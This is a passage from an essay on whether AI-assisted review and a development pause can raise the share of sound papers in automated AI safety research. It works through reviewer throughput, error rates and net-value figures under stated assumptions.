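Sceptical forecasts of AI progress have a poor recent record, so pessimists also have reason to be careful here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, those forecasts were about research where progress can be scored, so their errors are only weak evidence that AI will also exceed expectations in research where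 it can't.

### Can better checking and more time close the gap?

Optimists can reply that AI researchers can help improve the inputs above, since much of the work on checking can itself be checked. Researchers can plant errors in papers, count how many an AI reviewer finds and train it to find more, which gives agents a measurable score to improve. According to a retrospective test at Anthropic, automatic review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused past incidents on its website. If an AI reviewer could catch a third of the unsound papers that human reviewers accept, without rejecting more sound ones, b would fall from 0.4 to 0.27 and the sound share of accepted papers would rise from 46% to 56%.

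The base rate may rise as well. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 proposed a better step than the human 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately chose cases where the human had gone wrong, and another copy of Claude judged the answers, knowing how each session ended. Still, the results are some evidence that research judgement is improving along with other capabilities.

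A pause makes these improvements worth waiting for. If the company spends the first year of a two-year halt entirely on tools for reviewers, and this halves both the time a review takes and the false acceptance rate, its reviewers read 6,000 papers in the second year and accept 1,440 sound ones and 840 unsound ones. The net value is 1,020 with h = 0.5 and 600 with h = 1. Two years of reading in the old way would give 600 and −240 respectively. The halving is an assumption, and tools tuned on planted errors may help much less with the kinds of error that nobody knows how to plant.

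More time would let reviewers read every paper, but it would not help them catch the errors they can't see. The 100 reviewers would need three years and four months to read all 10,000 papers. They would then have accepted 2,400 sound papers and 2,800 unsound ones, so the share of accepted papers that are sound would still be 46%. A second reading of every accepted paper would extend the work to about five years and raise the share to 63%, and a third would extend it to about six years and raise the share to 77%. These gains assume that each reading is independent of the last. If reviewers miss the same errors, later readings add little.

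A longer pause probably helps most by reducing h. During a halt, no company is deploying a stronger system based on the research. An unsound paper still wastes time, but other papers may contradict it, or an experiment may expose it, before it can do any other harm. Someone has to look for the contradictions, though, and software that scores papers one at a time won't find them.

The pause also gives researchers time to develop a second approach that doesn't depend on the assumptions of the first. In the ten-paper example, this raised the multiplier from 4 to 38. Agents may not do this unless directed to, since nearly all their methods for reducing sycophancy in the August 2026 study of benchmarked failures were versions of one published idea. A company would have to set aside part of its computing budget for approaches that look less promising, and keep paying for them even while work on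 the favourite approach keeps producing favourable papers.
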